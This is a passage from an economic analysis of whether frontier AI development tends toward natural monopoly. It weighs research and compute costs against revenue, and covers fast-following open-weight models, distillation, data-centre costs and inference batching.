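These figures mostly cover the final training run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer does smaller experiments to decide how to build the model, and some attempts fail. Afterwards, the developer tests the model and trains it further for particular uses. Cottier and colleagues estimated that all this work brings the total compute to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They estimated the hardware cost of the whole GPT-4 project at $90 million.

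Developing a frontier model also takes a large staff. OpenAI credited 25 contributors on GPT-3 and 284 on GPT-4. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost, and electricity for only 2 to 6 per cent. They warned against projecting the staff share forward from so few models, and it has probably fallen since, because spending on compute has grown so quickly. Their totals exclude the cost of acquiring data and most of the cost of the buildings.

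Since then, building virtual environments for models to practise in has become a more important fixed cost. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct answers. According to Goldstein and Salib, progress now depends mainly on how many good environments a company's engineers have built. This weakens Narechania and Sitaraman's argument that a leader's users supply it with training data its rivals can't match, but it adds another large cost that every developer must pay before it sells anything.

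All of these are fixed costs. A company has to pay the researcher whose idea failed, whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. To stay at the frontier, it also has to keep paying, because the next model needs its own experiments. The relevant fixed cost is therefore the annual research budget, which is much larger than the cost of a training run.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If half of that went to research and training, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how the company divided its compute, that half cost about $8 billion, or eight times the supposed cost of training GPT-5. The $8 billion also paid for smaller models, video generation and long-range research, and a leaner rival might need less. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would put research and training at about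 $25 billion if the split stayed the same.

Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's, or about $6.5 billion. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic would double its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Assuming that Anthropic also devotes half of its compute to research, its research compute cost about $3.3 billion in 2025 and was running at $12 billion a year by mid-2026. The assumption may not hold, because a company with fast-growing sales may have to move chips from research to serving customers.

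### Whether the market can pay for it

Goldstein and Salib accept that these sums look enormous, but argue that the fixed cost should be judged relative to the demand available to cover it, rather than in absolute terms. They take a training cost of $1 billion, add $5 billion for inference, and compare the total with the more than $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. They conclude that fixed costs do not exclude competitors from a market where a $1 billion investment helps generate over $10 billion in revenue.

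They are right about the ratio, which also determines the number of developers in the Cournot entry formula, √(S/F). If OpenAI's customers spend $13 billion and the fixed cost is $1 billion, the formula gives 3.6, so those customers alone could support three developers. The whole market could support more.

The $1 billion figure is the weak point in Goldstein and Salib's ratio. They acknowledge in a footnote that frontier developers operate at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to "massive investments in research, development, and growth". Most of that research spending is a fixed cost of staying at the frontier, and including it in the ratio, which they do not do, changes the answer considerably.

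In 2025, revenue was $13 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $4 billion for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose about tenfold during the year to $9 billion. For 2026, the latest comparable figures are annualised rates of $25 billion for OpenAI in March, according to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite, and nearly $45 billion for Anthropic in May. The fixed cost in the table is the average of the two companies' research compute.

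| Revenue and fixed cost compared | Market spending (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | √(S/F) | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 revenue and one training run | $13 billion | $1 billion | 3.6 | 3 |
| Both companies' 2025 revenue and 2025 research | $17 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.7 | 1 |
| Both companies' 2026 revenue rate and 2026 research | $70 billion | $18.5 billion | 1.9 | 1 |
| Both companies' 2026 revenue rate and 2025 research | $70 billion | $5.6 billion | 3.5 | 3 |

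When each year's revenue has to cover the same year's research, the market falls just short of supporting two firms. This is the best numerical evidence for the first premise of the argument from scale, but it depends on which firm's research budget is used as the fixed cost. The 2026 market supports two developers if the fixed cost is Anthropic's $12 billion, but only one if it is OpenAI's $25 billion.

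The last row may be the fairest comparison, because research done in 2025 produced many of the models that customers paid for in 2026. It shows room for three firms, close to Amodei's forecast of three or four. But this depends on the market continuing to grow quickly. If revenue stopped growing, a developer would have to pay for research out of a market no larger than the year before, and the rows with room for fewer firms would apply until the remaining developers cut their budgets.

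Two things would raise the number of firms. First, the revenue figures leave out Google, xAI, Meta and every Chinese developer, because few of them report what they earn from AI models alone. Supporting three firms with research budgets of $18.5 billion each would take about $167 billion of spending. Second, some developers don't need the AI market to cover their costs. Google and Meta can pay for research from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra note that Meta could give its Llama models away because its main business does not depend on selling access to them. Including salaries, which the table leaves out, would lower the number. If they added even a quarter to the 2026 fixed cost, the formula would give 1.7 firms instead of 1.9.

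Research budgets are also partly a choice, as in Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute partly because investors will fund it and rivals are spending heavily. If the money ran out, it could train less ambitious models and stay in business, provided its rivals also had to cut spending. The table therefore shows how many firms could afford to spend at current rates, which may be fewer than the market could support if everyone spent less.

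Anthropic's accounts give a more direct test of whether a developer can fund itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports on the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from revaluing notes held by investors as the company's shares became more valuable. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

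This is a sharp change from 2025, when Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Mowshowitz also points out that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. It therefore spent only about $10 billion more than it earned in getting from its founding in 2021 to the front of the industry. A company starting today would probably need more, because the frontier is further ahead and the incumbents already have customers. Still, many large firms and most rich governments could afford several times that amount.

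OpenAI's planned compute bill for 2026 is twice its annualised revenue in March, so it will need investors' money unless its sales grow very fast. Another frontier developer can now cover its costs, but OpenAI cannot yet. This difference could be an early sign that the market has room for only one frontier developer, or it could just reflect OpenAI's decision to build more capacity ahead of demand.

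The evidence points against another part of the premise, that fixed costs are rising relative to the market. Between the 2025 and 2026 rows of the table, average research spending rose 3.3-fold and revenue about fourfold. Comparing a full year's revenue with a later annualised rate somewhat overstates revenue growth, and two companies over little more than a year are too little data to establish a trend. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. But there is no sign so far that costs are steadily outgrowing revenue, as they would have to for the argument to hold.

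### When running the model costs as much as developing it

The case for natural monopoly also assumes that running a model is cheap. A single answer is cheap, but a model is commercially useful only if it answers a great many queries, so Vipra and Korinek called the cost of inference "more difficult to analyze." Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that inference at scale takes substantial resources, citing an estimate that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers, at about $200,000 each, to offer ChatGPT to every Bing user. That comes to $4 billion of hardware, five times the cost of the machines that trained GPT-4.

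Inference has since become a large part of developers' spending. At OpenAI it accounted for the other half of the 2025 compute bill, roughly $8 billion, so RAND's description of inference as the less significant cost no longer fits the industry's largest developer. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, push the cost up further. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* notes that agents use far more tokens per task than earlier products did, so the cost of using AI can rise even while the price of each token falls. Epoch AI also reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

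Duplicating research is less wasteful when inference makes up a larger share of compute spending. Suppose two developers shared OpenAI's 2025 customers and each paid for a research programme as large as OpenAI's. The total compute bill would rise from $16 billion to $24 billion, or by 50%. If inference made up 90% of a single developer's compute bill, a second research programme would add only 10%. The market would still count as a natural monopoly, but competition could easily be worth more to customers than the small saving from having a single firm.

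Heavier use of inference makes room for more firms only if customers spend more in total. The entry formula does not include the cost of an additional answer. When running costs rise for every developer, they all charge more, and the share of revenue left to pay for research depends on how many competitors they face. Total spending has risen so far because agents are useful enough for people to pay for them.

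Running costs are also well below prices for at least one leading company. Anthropic's compute cost about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to quarterly figures that Epoch AI cites. If half of this went to inference, the company kept about 72 per cent of its revenue after running costs, close to the three quarters in Amodei's stylised example. The same calculation for OpenAI in 2025 gives only about 38 per cent, perhaps because the company serves hundreds of millions of free users. In both cases customers pay much more than the cost of the electricity and chip time their requests use, and the difference has to cover research.

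Long contracts make part of the cost of inference fixed as well. Almazora reports a compute bill of $518 billion in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz, writing a month later, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is more than eleven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. A developer that has reserved chips for years generally has to pay for them even if customers leave, whereas one that rents by the hour can cut its costs. Like any incumbent with sunk costs, the developer with reserved chips therefore has a strong reason to cut prices when a newcomer arrives. The contracts will secure Anthropic's supply if demand grows as it expects, but if demand falls short, such contracts could bankrupt even a developer that could afford its research budget.

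## Copying, cheaper training and open-weight models

A company needs a research budget like OpenAI's or Anthropic's to match each of their models, but it may need far less to stay a few months behind. Goldstein and Salib base much of their case against natural monopoly on this difference. They write that "fast-following competition is both cheap and highly effective". If they are right, followers can cheaply erode a lead, and premise 2 of the argument from scale is false.

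They give two reasons. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, and capability rises so slowly with compute that a developer with much less compute should end up only slightly behind. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers of closed models such as Claude sell access and keep the parameters to themselves.

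### How quickly training gets cheaper

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

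Goldstein and Salib use this estimate, but newer ones are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate covers all of a model's training, including the reinforcement learning that older estimates mostly leave out. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. Depending on how one averages the levels, that minimum falls by between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

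The table shows how much of the leader's original training compute a follower would need at some of these rates.

| Yearly saving | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the recent range) | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| 2.8-fold (2012–2023 estimate) | 71% | 59% | 35% |
| 10-fold (recent best guess) | 46% | 32% | 10% |
| 60-fold (highest estimate) | 26% | 13% | 2% |

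Goldstein and Salib's conclusion depends on the faster rates. At the halving time they cite, a follower that waited six months would still need 59 per cent of the leader's compute, so catching up would not be cheap. At Epoch AI's best guess, it would need about a third. But Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because few developers disclose their training compute and models reach top scores on most benchmarks too soon to allow comparisons over long periods.

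Better methods also help the leader. If everyone can train ten times as efficiently after a year, a developer with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much effective compute. Cheaper training lets the follower reach today's frontier, but by then the leader has used the same savings to advance beyond it.

Some methods favour larger developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer that language models use today. The saving in compute grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, it was 6.3-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. A developer confined to small runs would therefore gain less from such an advance. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸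 operations, about twenty million times fewer than GPT-4's training, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

Large advances may also take a lot of compute to discover. A University of Chicago team's review, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest improvements. Followers can still copy an improvement once a leader has paid for the experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months and from limited public information.

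### What ten times the compute buys

Goldstein and Salib's other reason comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when developers choose the size of the model well, the loss L falls with training compute C as

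L ∝ C^(−0.05).

1. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which is a fall of about 11 per cent.
2. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.794, a fall of about 21 per cent.
3. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore have a loss only 12 per cent higher. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the later research and reports an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly every study that fits this simple formula.

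A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in what a model can do. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. If, for example, the loss is 2.0 and 1.6 of it is irreducible, an 11 per cent fall removes 0.22, which is more than half of the 0.4 that any model could remove.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake on one step in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step task, while a model that makes one on one step in 200 has a 61 per cent chance. On a 500-step task the chances are 0.7 per cent and 8 per cent, so the better model succeeds about twelve times as often. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which would narrow the difference, but the better model is probably better at repairs too.

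*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, by their time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, even though it reduced the loss by only about 11 per cent.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has no reason to exaggerate the gap. It estimates that buyers need a closed model for tasks that would take a skilled person between 8 and 12 hours. For tasks that take an hour, buyers can use either kind and will pick the cheaper one.

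Capability measured by loss rises slowly with compute, as Goldstein and Salib say, but buyers do not pay for a lower loss. Nathan Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, even though open models have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task drops sharply.

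### DeepSeek-V3 and the cost of following

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the main stage of training took less than two months. On standard benchmarks, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's comparable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

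*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported, though some people doubted its figures. The stronger criticism is that $5.576 million isn't the full cost of developing the model. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek did to choose its methods and data. It also excludes salaries.

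Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published training costs also leave out research, and that now that the research exists, anyone can build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. This is a good answer for a company that wants to match V3, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the frontier has to keep paying for research, as the leaders do.

They also describe V3 as arriving "just a year after GPT-4's release", but the gap was 21 months. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3's training took about 6.4 times fewer operations than GPT-4's. Ho and colleagues' halving time implies a 6.2-fold saving over 21 months. V3 also scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 133 points to GPT-4's 126. DeepSeek thus did somewhat better than the historical trend, but by less than the $5.576 million figure seems to suggest.

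Followers' total compute budgets are a better guide to the cost of following, which is far more than $5.576 million but much less than the cost of leading. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, did together. If Anthropic's cloud bill was about $6.5 billion, the two together spent less than $650 million. They spent much more of this on experiments than on final training runs, so they still had to pay for research despite copying. But in June 2026 Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

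### Training on another model's outputs

Followers can save more by learning from the leader's finished model. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 reasoning models to improve V3.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. How closely they matched R1 depended heavily on their size, especially on harder problems. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 97 per cent, a 32-billion-parameter model 94 per cent and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 84 per cent. On a harder mathematics examination, the scores in the same order were 80, 73 and 29 per cent.

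Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A distilled model may also do well mainly on the benchmarks its developer had in mind. A developer that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to build practice environments and do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

Leading developers object to rivals doing this with their models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect something similar of GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to Axios,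 and the suspicion is unproven.

Distillation makes it hard for a leader to recover the cost of research, since competitors can get part of the benefit for the price of some queries. It doesn't help a follower get ahead of the leader, because the follower is learning from a model that already exists.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no clear trend: it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Followers have kept this pace while the cost of frontier training has risen steeply,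 which is the best evidence for Goldstein and Salib's view.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Its method counts an open model as caught up if the difference in scores could be due to measurement error. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so this gap is about seven months of progress.

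Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on those with secret questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model released six months earlier. For hacking skills, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3, which in October 2026 was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of these skills. In a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months. About half a year is a reasonable overall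 estimate, and Raschka's 93 days is near the low end.

Open models now account for a substantial share of use, although nobody has figures for the whole market. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. OpenRouter passes requests on to many different models, so its customers are people who like to switch. Its rankings overstate the share of open models because, as Epoch AI points out, most people who use Claude don't go through it. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and half used both. But developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one.

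### When leaders keep their best models to themselves

All of these lags compare models the public can use. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

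The time a company uses a model privately before release adds to the real lag between leading and open models. If a leader uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it six months after that release, the leader has had it for ten months before anyone could download an equivalent. If the leader never releases the model, outsiders cannot measure the gap.

Withholding a model would also make it harder for rivals to keep up. They cannot distil a model they cannot query, and they are slower to copy a breakthrough they don't know about. Some knowledge would still leak as researchers changed jobs and talked to one another. Rivals would also continue to make their own discoveries, so they would probably fall further behind but keep improving.

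This secrecy can lengthen a leader's lead in capability, but it can also weaken the revenue that supports that lead. The leader still has to fund its research by selling its older models, and followers can catch up with those. If Anthropic released nothing new for six months, open models would roughly match everything it sold, at a time when its research compute was already costing about $12 billion a year. It would then have to cut its prices, find investors or a government to pay, or earn money from the secret model in some other way. The Axios report also describes two companies in this position, so each would still have a rival even with a large secret lead over the followers.

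Followers can also stop sharing their models. In April 2026, Epoch AI described Alibaba as moving towards closed releases and Meta as wavering over whether to publish its next models. A follower that keeps its new models closed still competes with the leader, but other developers can't build on those models for free.

### What followers do to prices

Prices fall quickly behind the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of this to more efficient algorithms. Mozilla found in August 2026 that an open model scoring two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a popular index cost 30 per cent as much. Companies behind the frontier can also raise their prices. DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output that same month, and more than quadrupled it for some output.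 But anyone can run a model whose weights are public, which limits how much a company can charge for it.

Competition from open-weight models has not stopped leading developers from earning large sums. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic successful, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. Yet they estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from nearly $45 billion in May 2026 to above $65 billion in August, just as good open models became available.

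Some of that money probably pays for convenience, since Mozilla finds that closed models come with security and privacy certifications that businesses need. Some of it pays for quality. In tests of professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points, equivalent to winning about 63 per cent of comparisons. Many businesses apparently think this is worth a much higher price.

Goldstein and Salib are largely right about prices, because a leader facing fast followers cannot charge monopoly prices for the same model for long. But if followers stay six months behind, the leader already has a newer model each time they match an older one, and for several months it alone decides who can use the newer model and for what.

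## Whether bigger data centres and larger fleets are cheaper

A half-year lead would be easier to keep if the leader could also produce each answer for less than its rivals, because it could undercut them and still have more money left for research. Premise 3 of the argument from scale is that larger operators have this cost advantage. The advantage favours a single firm only if the minimum efficient scale, the output at which average cost stops falling noticeably, is close to the size of the whole market.

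### What a gigawatt costs in a year

Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned and run by a hyperscaler (a company with a very large fleet of data centres, such as Google or Microsoft). It estimates that the data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. Most of that is the purchase cost of equipment and buildings, which Epoch AI converts into yearly payments that cover wear and the return investors expect. Each year's payment is 24 per cent of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13 per cent for buildings, which last longer.

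Servers account for most of the total cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware. Servers draw about seven eighths of the power that a site's computing equipment uses, and network switches and other machines draw the rest. A gigawatt of computing equipment therefore costs about $26 billion in hardware and $12 billion in buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land. At the two yearly rates, that comes to $6.3 billion a year for hardware and $1.6 billion for everything else.

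The electricity bill follows from Epoch AI's inputs:

1. Equipment rated at 1 GW runs at 71 per cent of its capacity on average, so it draws 0.71 GW.
2. Cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, which brings the total to 0.81 GW.
3. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours.
4. At 8.34 cents each, these cost about $0.59 billion.

Electricity is about 7 per cent of the annual cost. The shares are approximate, because the three items already add up to $8.5 billion and leave no room for maintenance, staff or taxes. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by about 7 per cent. Free electricity would save an operator the same amount, slightly less than a 10 per cent discount on its hardware would.

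Other estimates also make electricity a minor cost. The Bernstein analyst Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and gets an annual bill of $1.3 billion, which would be 14 per cent of the total in Epoch AI's model. *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by CRA, a consultancy that advises energy companies, concludes that the costs of generating capacity and energy "may be a relatively small factor". Cheap power alone is therefore unlikely to let one operator undercut the rest. Getting power late is much more expensive. If finished servers and buildings stand idle for a month, the owner loses about $0.66 billion, which is more than a year's electricity costs in Epoch AI's model.

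The total depends far more on how long the servers last. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. A large company might get more years out of its chips by moving old ones to easier work. Google and Meta, for example, also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts. But a smaller owner could get some of the same benefit by renting out its old chips for easier work, so it is unclear how much size helps.

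### Buildings, bulk orders and borrowing

Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data centre gives an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt. This is 21 per cent less than the $10.8 million in an earlier version, by Amelia Michael, which described a 100 MW data centre. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Epoch AI also replaced the model's H100-based servers with systems built on Nvidia's newer GB200 and updated some of the prices.

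Epoch AI's model could not measure well whether larger sites cost less per unit of capacity. Epoch AI estimates the number of servers and substations from a site's capacity and multiplies each by a unit price, so most costs grow roughly in proportion to size by assumption.

Buildings and their equipment account for about a fifth of a data centre's annual cost, so if one giant site were 10 per cent cheaper to build than several smaller ones, the total would fall by less than 2 per cent. Eliminating the power overhead would save less than 1 per cent. The overhead matters more at peak load, because it limits how many chips a given grid connection can support. Epoch AI estimates that it reaches about 40 per cent at peak. If better cooling cut it to 20 per cent, the same connection could support 17 per cent more equipment. But much of that improvement comes from choosing an efficient cooling system,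 which smaller sites can also do.

Discounts on hardware could be worth more, since hardware is about three quarters of the cost. The prices the largest buyers pay are mostly secret. Rental prices are easier to observe, and they depend on commitment at least as much as on size. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) gives Microsoft's list price for an H100 as $6.98 an hour and notes that customers pay only 30 to 70 per cent of list price if they reserve chips in advance or accept that the provider may take them back at short notice. Smaller companies can get either discount too.

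Large buyers may gain more from being served first when parts are scarce. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to AI chips are sold out into 2026–27. A large buyer with a long contract will get its chips while others wait. Its orders can also push up the price it pays, because they are a noticeable part of demand.

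Cheaper borrowing measurably lowers the cost of hardware. If servers last five years, Epoch AI's yearly payment of 24 per cent of the hardware's price implies a cost of capital of about 6.4 per cent. A company whose investors demanded 10 per cent would pay 26.4 per cent a year. For a gigawatt's hardware, that would add about $0.6 billion a year, as much as if the company's electricity price doubled.

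Companies with strong credit can borrow more cheaply, whatever the size of their data centres, and can extend this advantage to others by guaranteeing their debt. *ai capex*, an unsigned compilation of company filings and reports, describes $27.3 billion of notes that a separate company, Beignet Investor, issued at 6.581 per cent. Without Meta's guarantee, the notes would fall below investment grade. The source is weak, but the arrangement is familiar in property finance.

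Even the largest companies can run out of cheap money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or spend their savings, and lenders usually charge higher interest as a company's debts grow.

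### Designing one's own chips

A company that designs its own AI chips, as Google does with its tensor processing units (TPUs), can avoid paying part of Nvidia's profit margin. Design is a fixed cost, so the design cost per chip falls as the company uses more chips. This saving probably favours the largest operators more clearly than any other available to a data centre owner.

Rasgon estimates that the same capital buys nearly 19 per cent more racks of servers when the chip supplier's margin is around 50 per cent, as with custom chips. Each rack then needs about 16 per cent less capital, which would save about $6 billion of the $38 billion of capital per gigawatt. This assumes that a rack of custom chips does as much useful work as a rack of Nvidia's, which depends on the chip and the software written for it.

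Suppose that designing a chip and writing its software costs $3 billion, and that the project pays for itself once the fleet reaches half a gigawatt. Doubling the fleet from 5 GW to 10 GW cuts the design cost from $0.6 billion to $0.3 billion per gigawatt, which saves less than 1 per cent of the capital cost per gigawatt. The $3 billion is only an illustration, but even at three times that figure the project would break even at 1.5 GW. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Several companies are therefore large enough to design chips.

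Companies that don't design chips can still benefit from the scale of those that do. Nvidia spreads its design costs over customers across the industry, though it charges them a high margin. Google rents out its TPUs, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. Anthropic's orders help pay for Google's chip programme, even though the chips help Anthropic compete with Google's own models.

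### Serving many users at once

The largest economy of scale in running AI comes from batching, in which a chip works on many users' requests together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the mechanism, which a small model on a single H100 can illustrate:

1. A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and then does about two arithmetic operations per parameter.
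2. If the model has 8 billion parameters, they fill 16 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading them all takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, and the chip's processors spend nearly all their time waiting.
3. If 100 users are each waiting for their next token, the chip can read the parameters once and do the arithmetic for everyone. This still takes 4.8 milliseconds, but it produces 100 tokens.
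4. At about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. From then on, doubling the number of users doubles the time, and the cost per token stops falling.

If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $2.70 with one user, 2.7 cents with 100 users and 0.9 cents with 300. With 600 users they still cost 0.9 cents, and everyone waits twice as long. In general the gain runs out at a batch of

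b* = pC / 2B,

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the number of operations the chip can do each second, and B is the number of bytes it can read each second. The number of parameters drops out of the formula. An operator with more than b* users should start a second copy of the model on another chip, and the second copy is no cheaper to run than the first.

Real systems are less efficient than this, but they follow the same pattern. Patil measured the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B, a model of this size, on one H100 at $6.98 an hour. Each request was for 256 tokens.

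| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.56 seconds |

Cost falls by 95 per cent between 1 and 25 requests a second. Beyond that it hardly falls, while the wait becomes unpleasant. Patil also considered an operator that promises to start 99 per cent of its answers within 0.3 seconds and then produce text quickly. The highest load tested that met this promise was 25 requests a second, at a cost 18 per cent above the minimum. At that rate one chip answers about 2.2 million requests a day. For a small model, then, batching brings no further economies of scale once a single chip is busy.

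*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), by the WiNGPT team at the Chinese company Winning Health, also found that cost per token falls as load rises, with diminishing returns. Patil reports that in the team's tests the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

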